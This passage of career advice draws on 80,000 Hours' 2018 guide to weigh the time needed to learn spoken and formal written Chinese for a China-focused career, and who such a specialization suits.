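Whether this career makes sense for someone depends a lot on whether they already read Chinese. In its 2018 guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that Chinese takes native English speakers about four times as long to learn as most European languages. Conversational fluency takes 6 to 18 months of full-time study, which 80,000 Hours thinks is probably worthwhile for a career involving China. It is much less sure about learning formal written Chinese, which takes at least several years. Policy documents use formal Chinese, so a beginner who wants to check translations would need those years of study to do the part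 of the work that software does best.

80,000 Hours thinks that specializing in China suits people with an interest in the country and a talent for humanities research, and that those with strong quantitative skills can probably do more good elsewhere. Anyone unsure of their interest can test it with a month of study in China before committing several years.
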